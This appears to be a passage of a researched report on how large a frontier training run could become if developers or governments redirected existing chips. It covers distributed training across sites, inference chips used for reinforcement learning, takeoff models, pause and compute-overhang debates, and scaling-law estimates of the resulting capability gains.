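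Even with few exchanges, fast sites in these methods have to wait for slow ones. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed that wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A coordinating program merges updates from the sites that have reported, without waiting for late or failed ones, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. Google used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions on links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that this was more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronisation, and that models trained this way averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, against 64.4% with ordinary training.

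Two of the team's other experiments resemble a sudden redirection of chips. In one, they started training on four groups of chips and intermittently used as many as sixteen. The larger groups of chips were available for half of the run's total compute, so the training time could at best have halved. It fell by 38%, compared with 20% for ordinary training, and the model was no worse. When they only doubled the number of groups, ordinary training got no faster, because moving the model to the new chips and exchanging gradients over longer distances took up the time saved. In the other experiment, they combined two generations of Google's TPUs. The slowest groups ran 18% behind the fastest, but the model was still as good as one from a fully synchronised run. Both experiments used models with only 2 billion parameters.

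The method also limits the damage from broken chips. Colossus 2 has roughly 600,000 chips, fewer than its H100-equivalent count because each Blackwell chip counts as more than two H100s. Douillard and Rush's team simulated a run of that size in which each chip failed once a year. Ordinary training spent 69% of the cluster's time on useful work, even when it could continue on the remaining chips after a failure. Splitting the run into 16 independent groups raised this to 96%. With 2.4 million chips, the figures were 40% and 86%. Real chips may be more reliable than the simulation assumed. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips while training Llama 3, or about one per chip every six years. At that rate, ordinary training on 600,000 chips would lose about a tenth of its time.

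#### How much efficiency is lost

Published estimates of how much compute is lost by splitting a run across sites disagree. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) draws on tests of DiLoCo at various sizes by Charles and colleagues, and concludes that going from one site to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every eightfold increase in sites reduces effective compute by that same factor, the total reduction is a factor of about 1.2 for 3 sites, 2.2 for 60 and 6 for 10,000.

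Google's newer results show almost no loss with eight groups, for models of up to 9 billion parameters. The results may disagree partly because an average over benchmarks is noisy and could easily hide a modest loss. The loss may also really shrink as models grow, as both Google papers suggest. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) points out that researchers have mostly compared pretraining loss and know little about how these models perform after fine-tuning. Google's team has since found no harm to post-training, again in small models.

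Epoch AI puts the largest public training runs over the internet at 6e22 to 6e23 FLOP, so Astra's run was about 1,700 to 17,000 times as large. In one of these runs, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, groups of machines trained separately for 38 minutes and then exchanged updates for 7, so communication took about 16% of the time. The model performed about as well as others with similar training compute. Compute for such runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and *DiLoCoX* (2025) presents a method for models above 100 billion parameters. A company with its own fibre would have a much easier task than these projects, which rely on whatever connections their volunteers and partners have.

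### What is different about the inference fleet

OpenAI's largest pool of chips outside research is the half of its fleet that serves users. Most of these chips can also train models. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips all do both, and Microsoft says it designed its Fairwater sites so that it could switch chips between workloads.

Hardware set up for training differs from hardware set up for serving users mainly in the connections between racks. A copy of a model that answers users has to fit on a small number of chips, and it never exchanges gradients with other copies. For a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits, the parameters take up 1 terabyte. Training the same model typically needs about 16 terabytes, because the chips also store gradients and running averages for each parameter. One of Nvidia's 72-chip racks has about 13 terabytes of fast memory, so it could serve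 several copies of the model, but training even one copy would take more than one rack.

An operator that builds a site purely for inference can therefore save money on the network. In Epoch's 23-site example, each rack has 28.8 terabits per second of outside bandwidth, enough to send the 16-terabit gradient in about 0.6 seconds. If an inference site had a tenth of that bandwidth, sending the gradient would take 5.6 seconds, longer than the 4.8-second training step. It is unclear how many sites have networks this weak. Cloud companies that rent chips to many customers have good reason to install the better network everywhere, since they don't know what the next customer will use the chips for.

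Inference chips are probably also more scattered, because a copy of the model can run wherever a company finds space and power. OpenAI's fleet includes Abilene, the Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin, and smaller Microsoft sites such as Goodyear in Arizona, which has about 210,000 H100e. Even if Microsoft gave OpenAI its share of the Fairwater sites, OpenAI would have about 2.2 million H100e at the three largest sites, less than half of the 5 million it should have in total at the end of 2026.

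Old chips are a fairly small problem because the stock has grown so fast. Chips sold before 2025 account for at most 17% of the computing power running at the end of 2026. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the B300 already accounted for most of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026, and the H100 for less than a tenth.

Differences between makers matter more. Each maker has its own software, so engineers have to rewrite and retune the most demanding parts of a training program for each kind of chip. Rounding also differs slightly between chips, which can make a long run unstable. Google's experiment with two generations of TPU avoided most of these problems because both use the same software. No one has published a large pretraining run that combined Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips.

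Anthropic would have the most trouble with this. Its largest site, New Carlisle, uses Amazon's chips, its rented capacity at Colossus 1 and 2 uses Nvidia's, and it also rents Google's TPUs. New Carlisle has only about a sixth of the 5 million H100e that Anthropic should have at the end of 2026. But Anthropic already runs Claude on all three makers' chips, so it has much of the software it would need to use them for inference.

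### Using inference chips for reinforcement learning

A chip can contribute to a run without taking part in the synchronised exchange. Generating synthetic data is ordinary inference, and so is generating the attempts that a model learns from in reinforcement learning. A developer could use a tightly connected core of chips to update the model and the rest of its fleet to generate the text it trains on.

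The connections to the chips that generate attempts can be slow, because those chips only have to receive new versions of the model and send back text. Sending a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes 80 seconds. Sending back a billion tokens of text, at about 4 bytes each, takes a third of a second. The core also doesn't have to wait for the new version to arrive everywhere, because asynchronous reinforcement learning generates attempts with a version of the model that is often two to five steps out of date. Synthetic data is even easier to generate this way, since the model that produces it doesn't have to change during the run.

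Prime Intellect has tested this on a fairly small scale. Its INTELLECT-2 run trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, using attempts generated on more than 800 separate machines. Epoch AI reports that the network generating the attempts used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model. The ratio was so high partly because Prime Intellect threw away groups of attempts that all did equally well, since the model could learn nothing from them.

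With the same ratio, a core of 1 million H100e at Abilene could use another 4 million H100e elsewhere to write attempts, which is OpenAI's whole expected fleet. Mixed hardware is also less of an obstacle, because the chips writing attempts only have to run the model. Small rounding differences between chips still matter because they mean the core trains on attempts from a slightly different version of the model, but researchers have methods to correct for this.

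However, these chips would add far fewer FLOP than the same number of chips in the core, because utilisation is low when a model generates text. If they achieve 10% utilisation and the core achieves 40%, 4 million of them perform as many FLOP as 1 million chips in the core. The run at Abilene would then use five times as many chips as the core alone but only about twice as many FLOP. In pretraining, a developer could use the additional chips only to generate some of the data. Scattered inference chips could therefore contribute to a run, but each should count for less than a chip in the core.

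### Low, central and high estimates

The usable fraction is the compute a run would get from a set of chips, divided by the compute those chips could deliver if they all worked at the utilisation of an ordinary single-site run. The estimates below are for 100-day runs on the chips that should be operating at the end of 2026. "Core" chips update the model, and "writers" generate attempts or synthetic data.

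| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's fleet, 5 million H100e** | | | |
| Core | 1 million at one site | 2.2 million at three sites, losing a fifth | 4 million at many sites, losing 5% |
| Writers | None | 2.8 million at a quarter of full value | 1 million at half of full value |
| Usable fraction | 20% | 50% | 86% |
| Multiple of Astra's run | 3.5 | 8.5 | 15 |
| **World's stock, 39 million H100e** | | | |
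| Core | 1.5 million at one site | 10 million at large Nvidia sites, losing half | 17 million at all large sites, losing 5% |
| Writers | None | 14 million at a quarter of full value | 16 million at half of full value |
| Usable fraction | 4% | 22% | 63% |
| Multiple of Astra's run | 5 | 30 | 84 |

The low estimates assume that training across sites fails at this scale and that the developer finds no use for distant inference chips. Companies already train across sites and use distant inference chips to some extent, so the true fractions are very likely higher.

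The central estimates use the efficiency losses implied by the DiLoCo results, about a fifth for three sites and about half for 60. For the world's stock, the core is Nvidia's chips at the large sites that Epoch tracks, assuming Nvidia's share there is 60%, as it is overall. Only half of the remaining chips are used as writers, because many are at small sites whose owners have never run the model. OpenAI could use all of its remaining chips, since most already run its models.

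The high estimates assume links as good as those in Epoch's 23-site example, and writers that reach 20% utilisation, the top of the range Denain and Wu consider. The high estimates for the world's stock also assume that engineers get Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips to work together in one core, and that three-quarters of the chips outside the core can join as writers.

In 2024, Epoch AI guessed that a single run might use 26% of AI data-centre capacity. That looks close to the central estimate for the world, but Epoch reached it differently, by assuming that one company would have a third of all capacity and put 80% of it into training, with no loss from the distance between data centres. OpenAI has only about 13% of the chips in operation, so the same method now gives about 10%.

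The central estimates also depend on whether generating text counts as part of the run. Generating attempts for reinforcement learning clearly counts, but Denain and Wu classify generating synthetic data as research. If all the chips that generate text were producing synthetic data, and that work were excluded, the usable fraction would fall to 36% for OpenAI's fleet and 13% for the world's stock.

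## How quickly the share could rise and where the rise would stop

A well-prepared developer could finish a run several times as large as its last one about four months after deciding to redirect its chips, with the run itself taking most of that time. Forecasters, however, have usually expected the largest run's share of the world's compute to rise over several years, to somewhere between a few percent and 10%.

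The rise in share would be a one-time gain, however fast it happened. A sixfold jump equals about 1.1 years of growth at the fivefold annual rate that training compute has kept up since 2020, and a jump to using every chip in the world equals about 2.5 years. Once the share stopped rising, the largest run could grow only as fast as the world's stock of chips.

### Davidson's takeoff model

In 2023, Tom Davidson published a model of AI progress at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, in which the compute share has its own growth rate and ceiling. Davidson wanted to estimate the length of "takeoff", the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The model measures progress by the effective compute of the largest training run:

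**Effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × world spending on FLOP × fraction of world FLOP in the largest run**

Software here means the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling it has the same effect as doubling the FLOP. The last factor is the compute share, which Davidson assumed would rise quickly after a "wake-up", when investors and governments recognise AI's economic potential. In the model, this happens when AI could automate about 6% of tasks.

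The table compares Davidson's growth rates with recent ones. The recent software and hardware figures come from Epoch AI, and the recent spending figure is the growth in capital spending at the largest cloud companies.

| Factor | Davidson, after wake-up (times per year) | Recent growth (times per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 1.4 | 3 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 at first, faster later | 1.35 |
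| World spending on FLOP | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Compute share | 2 to 3 | About 1 |

The compute share's growth is given as a range because Davidson's summary is inconsistent. It gives the growth as roughly threefold a year, but also as a continuous rate of 72%, which only doubles the share each year. The doubling fits the other results better. In a simple version of the model without AI automation, effective compute grows about fivefold a year while the share is rising and 2.5-fold a year once it stops, so the rising share must account for a factor of two.

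Davidson expected the largest run to use about 10% of the world's FLOP a few years after the wake-up. According to the summary, the share could still rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but by 2030 the remaining factor would shrink to between 10 and 100. This implies a starting share of 0.001% to 0.01% if the ceiling was 10%, or 0.01% to 0.1% if Davidson was counting up to all the world's compute.

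Even the higher range looks low. The largest run Davidson knew of had used 3e24 FLOP, about 0.2% to 0.4% of what the chips running in mid-2022 could perform in 100 days, or 0.1% of what they could perform in a year. OpenAI had also already trained GPT-4, with perhaps seven times as much compute. Much of the rise Davidson expected after the wake-up had therefore happened before the report came out. The share needs to grow only about eightfold from 1.2% in 2026 to reach 10%, which would take three years if it doubled annually and two if it tripled.

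The share rose about that fast between 2020 and 2022, but it has stayed near 1% since then because the world's stock of chips grew much faster than Davidson assumed. In the model, spending and hardware progress together increase the supply of compute only about 1.6-fold a year at first, while the actual stock has recently grown 2.6-fold a year.

How quickly the share can rise affects how sudden takeoff could be. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson put the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year at about 15%, even without any break in the trend, and said using a larger fraction of the world's chips plays a central role in such cases. If the step from 20% to full automation requires a 100-fold increase in effective compute, a tenfold rise in the share covers half of it on a logarithmic scale, and takeoff lasts two to three years even without help from AI automation.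 If the step requires a 10,000-fold increase, the same rise covers only a quarter, and takeoff lasts about eight years.

*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* later put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's model. Each year, training compute had grown four- to fivefold and algorithms had become three times as efficient. Effective compute had therefore grown about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original model. This change alone moved the model's date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Progress was faster than Davidson expected, even though the compute share contributed little to it after 2022.

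### The AI 2027 compute forecast

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Its hardware supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), estimates future chip production from the capacity for advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which Dean expected to be the main bottlenecks. Dean projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it 1.5-fold, so that company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year.

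Dean assumed, for illustration, that OpenAI would remain the leading company. The forecast shares for 2025 and 2026 below come from applying the 1.5-fold growth to Dean's 5% for the end of 2024.

| | Forecast | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, 16 million running |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | 39 million running |
| OpenAI's share, end of 2025 | 7.5% | 9% of chips sold, 11% of chips running |
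| OpenAI's share, end of 2026 | 11% | 13% of chips running |
| Growth of OpenAI's compute, 2024 to 2026 | 12-fold | 13-fold |

The forecast has held up well so far, although the estimates for the end of 2026 are themselves extrapolations. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, faster than Dean expected, but Dean started from a higher figure for 2024. OpenAI's share rose in 2025 as its compute grew about 4.5-fold. The share should rise much less in 2026, because OpenAI's compute should grow a little under threefold and the world's stock almost as fast.

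Dean's share covers everything one company uses compute for, so the largest run's share is much smaller. Dean expected the leading company to have about 20% of the world's compute at the end of 2027 and to use about a fifth of that for training runs, so all of its training runs together would use about 4% of the world's compute. The comparable figure for OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 was roughly 0.6%. The rest of the leading company's compute would go mostly to experiments, synthetic data, customers and AI systems doing research. Dean considered this split between uses much more speculative than the forecast of chip production, because it depends on AI research becoming largely automated in 2027.

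### The calendar of a sudden switch

Neither forecast covers the case where a developer suddenly moves most of its chips to one run. No company has published a schedule for doing so, but each step's duration can be roughly estimated.

A developer can free its research chips within hours, because training jobs save their progress and can stop and resume. Taking chips from free users would be nearly as quick. Paying customers would need notice, or the developer would have to accept damage to its business. Rented chips can also change hands quickly, as when Anthropic took over Colossus 1. A government would probably need weeks to issue priority orders, and several months if the owners went to court.

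Connecting the chips could take longer. CoreWeave needed between a few weeks and three months to install new racks, and rewiring racks that already have power and cooling should take no longer than that. New fibre between distant sites could take a year or more if there were no spare cables to lease. A developer in a hurry would therefore use the links it has and accept the losses from exchanging updates less often.

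Trial runs take little time on a fleet this large. If OpenAI had planned a run of 6e27 FLOP on its whole fleet at the end of 2025, a trial run with a hundredth of that compute would have taken about six days on the 290,000 H100e that GPT-6 Astra's run used. Engineers would want several trial runs, with time between them to fix problems, so one or two months seems realistic. Some problems appear only at full scale, though, and could delay the large run by days or weeks.

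The larger run would also need more data. A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a run of 1e27 FLOP would use about 58 trillion tokens and a run of 6e27 FLOP about 141 trillion. If the developer generated the additional 83 trillion tokens with a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, 290,000 H100e at 10% utilisation would take about a week. Checking that the text is varied and accurate enough to train on would probably take much longer than generating it.

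| Step | Prepared developer, own chips | Government, several companies' chips |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the chips | Days | 1–6 months |
| Connecting and testing them | 1–4 weeks | 2–6 months |
| Trial runs and data | Finished beforehand | 1–3 months, partly at the same time |
| The run | 100 days | 100 days |
| Total | About 4 months | 6–15 months |

A developer can do the trial runs, prepare the data and improve its network while its chips still serve customers, so outsiders might notice nothing unusual until the last few weeks before the run. A government would find it much harder to prepare in secret, because engineers from competing companies would first have to agree on one model and one set of software.

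### Lengthening the run

A developer can also enlarge a run by using the same chips for longer. The 290,000 H100e that Astra's run probably used could perform 2.6e27 FLOP in 8.6 months, almost as much as all of OpenAI's research chips at the end of 2025 could perform in 100 days. The compute share would not change, because the world's other chips would also perform more FLOP in that time.

That figure of 8.6 months is Epoch AI's estimate of the longest worthwhile run. If a developer wants a model by a certain date, a longer run has to start earlier, with older algorithms and chips. At some point, the extra weeks add less than the company would gain by waiting for better ones. If algorithms and hardware together improve at a continuous rate *g*, the useful size of a run that ends on a given date is proportional to:

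**length × e^(−g × length)**

This is greatest when the training run lasts 1/*g*. Epoch assumes that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, for a combined improvement of about 4-fold. That makes *g* about 1.4 a year and the best length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Uncertainty about the growth rates gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

By the same formula, lengthening a run from 100 days to 8.6 months raises its FLOP 2.6-fold but its useful size only 1.4-fold. A six-month run reaches 94% of the maximum useful size. If algorithms improved faster, at tenfold a year, the best length would fall to about four and a half months.

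Developers may already have used most of the room to lengthen runs. Epoch's trend in run length reaches the limit around May 2027, which implies that frontier runs lasted about seven and a half months in late 2026. Other estimates put leading runs at only two to four months. Epoch finds that longer training accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so overall growth could slow when runs stop getting longer, unless developers use more chips instead. Epoch thinks that, with some engineering work, developers could add newly acquired chips in the middle of a run.

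### How many years a jump is worth

The compute share cannot exceed 100%. Redirecting chips therefore raises the level of training compute without raising its long-run growth rate. To convert a jump into years of ordinary growth, divide its logarithm by the logarithm of the annual growth factor:

**Years = log(multiple) ÷ log(annual growth)**

The table uses the multiples for the end of 2025 and three growth rates: the fivefold trend in training compute since 2020, the 2.6-fold growth of the world's stock, and the roughly twofold growth between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra.

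| Chips assigned to the run | Multiple | Years at 5× | Years at 2.6× | Years at 2× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's whole fleet | 6 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Five leading developers | 21 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| All chips in the world | 55 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

Jumps in the size of the largest run are usually measured against its fivefold annual growth, which probably makes future jumps look too small. Part of that growth came from longer runs. If neither the length of the largest run nor its share of the world's AI compute keeps rising, the run can grow only as fast as the stock of compute, which grows 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, a sixfold jump would put a developer almost two years ahead.

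These figures assume that every chip works as well as it would in an ordinary run. At fivefold annual growth, each halving of the usable compute shortens the lead by about five months. If only 22% of the world's stock were usable, as in the central estimate for the end of 2026, the lead would shrink from 2.5 years to about 1.5. A government that spent nine months organising its project, without getting more chips in the meantime, would also lose nine months of its lead.

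After the jump, training compute would grow more slowly or even fall. Suppose OpenAI used its whole fleet for a training run of 6e27 FLOP, then returned the chips to serving customers and running experiments. If its normal runs started at 1e27 FLOP and grew 2.6-fold a year, they would take almost two years to match that run. If the company instead kept the whole fleet on training, its next run could be larger only by as much as the fleet had grown.

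The share would probably stop rising well before 100%, because some chips have to serve customers and run experiments. With the chips that should be running at the end of 2026, Davidson's 10% would allow a run 13 times as large as Astra's. Growth of fivefold a year would produce that increase in 1.6 years. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* assumed that companies could gather about 10% to 40% of existing chips for distributed training. At 40%, the run could be 54 times as large as Astra's. Both ceilings are assumptions about what companies would choose, so a government in an emergency might exceed them.

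### When the leading developers have most of the chips

A slower version of the same process is already under way, as the leading developers take a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI illustrates how far this could go with a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and passing 80% within five.

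Events in 2026 have been close to this illustration. Together, the two companies had about 18% of the running stock at the end of 2025, and they should have about 26% at the end of 2026 if each has 5 million H100e by then. If their share keeps growing by a third a year, it will reach 80% around the end of 2030. Epoch notes that developers would run out of room to increase their shares sooner if four or five of them were all growing this fast.

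Once a few companies have most of the chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. To keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even with better chips. Starting from Epoch's figure of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $8 trillion by 2030. Epoch considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Otherwise, the growth of compute at the leading developers would slow, though Epoch does not expect progress to stop, since even constant spending would add to the stock of chips for years.

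This gradual absorption would also shrink the largest possible sudden jump. If OpenAI had 40% of the world's compute and still gave a sixth of its own compute to its largest run, that run would use almost 7% of the world total. The company could still make the run six times as large by stopping everything else. But using all the world's chips would make it only 15 times as large, compared with 55 times at the end of 2025, so government consolidation would add much less to what one company could do alone.

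### When the unused margin grows again

The share has more room to jump suddenly whenever the stock of chips grows faster than the largest run. This probably happened between GPT-4 and early 2024, until training Grok 4 used up the extra room, and it has been happening again in 2026. The room would also grow if developers or governments held back training runs while factories kept making chips.

Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, is a small example. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy it. He adds that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals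 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to work such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) reports that the delay doesn't apply to research other than pretraining. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation of models and would use the chips for post-training in the meantime. That is possible, and the chips are very unlikely to be idle, but they would still count towards the margin because Anthropic could move them to a single run later.

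Six weeks adds little to that margin. The world's stock, growing 2.6-fold a year, increases by about 12% in that time. Anthropic's own fleet, which has been growing about fourfold a year, would grow by about 17%. The January run would be about 17% larger than the one planned for November if it used the same share of the fleet.

#### Whether a pause stores up a later jump

Critics of pausing AI development often argue that a pause creates a "compute overhang". If developers stop enlarging their runs while chip production continues, they can start a much larger run when the pause ends. Capabilities that would have arrived in several steps might then arrive in one, leaving less time to study them. After a one-year halt, the next run could be 2.6 times as large as the last one while using the same share of the world's AI compute. After a two-year halt, it could be nearly seven times as large.

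The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) can be used to estimate how much a pause in research would delay AI progress. In it, installed compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling the compute used for research doubles the pace of progress. AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating programming to surpassing human experts in every scientific field. If all capability research stopped for a year at the start of this period while companies kept installing chips, research would resume with four times as much compute and start twice as fast. The 18 months would shrink to about 11, so the year's pause would delay the end point by only about five months.

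The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that chip production continues at full speed during a pause. Its fourfold annual growth is close to that of the leading developers' fleets but faster than that of the world's stock. A long pause would probably also discourage investment, since companies buy chips partly because they expect better models to earn more. If a pause also stopped companies from installing new chips, research in the model would resume at its old pace, and a one-year pause would delay the end point by a full year.

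Another reply is that a pause can store up more than chips. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats unused investment, hardware progress and software progress as three separate pools. In the model, takeoff begins at a fixed level of capability and ends when developers have used up all three. Anything they use before takeoff can't speed it up, so letting training runs grow now leaves less room for a jump later. The effect of a pause therefore depends on which of the three it holds back. The model's parameters are partly arbitrary, so it shows how the argument works but not how large the effect would be.

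How much time a pause gains also depends on what it restricts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of its research continues, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic has also said it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. If it did so throughout takeoff, Lifland estimates that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Lifland prefers a cap on all compute used for AI research, which would also cover the experiments that continue when only pretraining stops.

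In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, and favors slowing down enough to build AI safely. On that view, a delay can be worthwhile even if developers later catch up in compute, as long as safety researchers use the time well. Whether they do is a separate question from how much compute accumulates during the delay.

A government that could enforce a pause could also limit how fast the largest run grows afterward. If it capped that growth at fivefold a year while the world's stock of AI compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, developers would need about a year and a half to use up the margin from a one-year pause. Without a cap, they could use all of it in their first run after the pause.

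## Whether a sudden jump in compute would produce a sudden jump in capability

A training run six times as large as GPT-6 Astra's would probably give its developer a better model, but the gain would likely be worth less than a year of ordinary progress. The gain could be much smaller if the developer ran short of good data or used methods untested at that scale. The clearest break in AI progress so far, in 2024, came from a new way of training rather than an unusually large run.

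### The smoothness argument

People who expect steady AI progress because its inputs grow steadily argue roughly as follows:

1. A model's capability follows the compute used to train it.
2. Training compute follows the supply of chips and the money to buy them.
3. Chips and money grow smoothly.

So capability grows smoothly too.

By redirecting existing chips to one training run, a developer can increase training compute faster than the supply of chips grows. This would produce a sudden jump in capability only if capability closely tracks compute. If training methods matter much more than compute, one very large run would change little, but smooth growth in chip production would also be a poor reason to expect smooth progress.

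Training compute has grown very regularly. In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, an AXRP podcast interview with the director of Epoch AI, the host recalls a story Daniel Kokotajlo wrote around 2021 in which the largest training run of 2024 used 5e25 FLOP. Epoch's estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra is the same, though Sevilla says it could be off by a factor of five.

By Sevilla's figures, better hardware explains only about a fifth of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Longer runs and lower-precision number formats explain some of the rest, but higher spending by companies is the main cause.

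Sevilla offers two guesses about why spending has risen so evenly. The first is that developers increase the size of their runs in steps to learn what works and avoid wasting a lot of money on a run that goes wrong. This guess draws on an interview with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who described scaling as something of an art. The second is that waiting makes a run cheaper. GPT-2 cost perhaps $100,000 to train in 2019, and five years later the researcher Andrej Karpathy trained an equivalent model for about $700.

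Both guesses are about what developers prefer, so a developer that feared losing a race could act differently. It would then have to train at a scale where it had little experience, using worse methods than it would have had a year later.

### What a larger run does to loss

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's pretraining loss from its size and the amount of its training data. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate this loss. As the model reads a text, it gives a probability to each token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A model that gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and a probability of 100% gives a loss of zero.

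The best-known scaling law comes from Google DeepMind researchers, who fitted it in 2022 to more than 400 models:

**Loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ parameters^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ tokens^0.28**

The 1.69 is a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. The table applies the formula to runs with 20 tokens per parameter.

| Training FLOP | Parameters, trillions | Tokens, trillions | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor |
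|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2e25 (GPT-4's size) | 0.4 | 8 | 1.835 | 0.145 |
| 1e27 (GPT-6 Astra's size) | 2.9 | 58 | 1.771 | 0.081 |
| 6e27 (6 times Astra) | 7.1 | 141 | 1.752 | 0.062 |
| 2e28 (20 times Astra) | 12.9 | 258 | 1.742 | 0.052 |

Six times more compute removes about 23% of the loss above the floor, and 20 times more removes about 36%. The 50-fold increase from GPT-4's size to Astra's lowers the predicted loss by 0.064. A further sixfold increase beyond Astra would lower it by 0.019, which is 30% of that reduction, and a 20-fold increase would lower it by 0.029, which is 45%.

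The researchers fitted the formula to runs thousands of times smaller than these, and current models have different designs and better data, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But every scaling law of this form has the same diminishing returns, so a jump in compute produces a much smaller drop in loss than its size might suggest.

### From loss to abilities

A small drop in loss can still make a large difference to what a model can do. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps succeeds 37% of the time. If it makes half as many mistakes, it succeeds 61% of the time.

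Some abilities also appear fairly suddenly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well, whatever their size and amount of data. On certain tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a threshold.

OpenAI's recent figures suggest that small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in ability. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 on OpenAI's test data, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. These losses can't be compared with those in the table, because OpenAI measures loss on different text. They also leave out the reasoning a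 model does before it answers, which accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4 and newer models.

Nobody knows how to predict the loss at which a given ability will appear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one on Earth predicted this for OpenAI's models. A developer could therefore forecast the loss of a run six times as large fairly well and still have little idea what the model could do.

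### Shortages of data and tasks

The formula assumes that a larger run has more data of the same quality, but developers may not have enough. Nesov assumes that about 200 trillion unique tokens are available for pretraining, perhaps half of them text. A run of 6e27 FLOP would ideally use 350 trillion tokens. A run of 2e28 FLOP, the size Nesov expects for 2028, would ideally use 900 trillion, or 4.5 times the assumed supply. These ideal amounts are higher than the table's because Nesov assumes sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and do best with more data per parameter used.

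A developer can partly make up for the shortage of data by repeating data and making the model bigger than would otherwise be ideal. For the 2028 run, Nesov suggests going through the data 2.1 times with a model that uses 2.1 times as many parameters per token. With unlimited data, that run would have about 30 times the effective compute of a 2026 run of 1.3e27 FLOP, since sparser designs add to the gain from the extra chips. Nesov guesses that the shortage lowers this to about 20 times. By that estimate, a 20-fold jump in compute would lose about a third of its benefit. A sixfold jump would lose less, since the data would fall short by a factor of only 1.75.

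The quality of the data matters as well as the amount. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used just 1e19 FLOP, so the balance may differ for frontier models. Redirecting chips doesn't by itself improve the data. A developer can use some of the chips to filter text or write more of it, but people still have to work out which text helps.

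Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, because the model needs tasks to practise on and a reliable way to score its attempts. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for reinforcement learning about tenfold every four months. Epoch thinks they could not go much faster, partly because good tasks take time to build. A developer that suddenly had six times as many chips would probably have to reuse old tasks or accept poorer ones.

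Returns also diminish when there are enough tasks. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to give "log-linear climbs" over many thousands of steps. In a log-linear climb, each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points to the model's score. A sixfold increase adds a little over three-quarters as many points.

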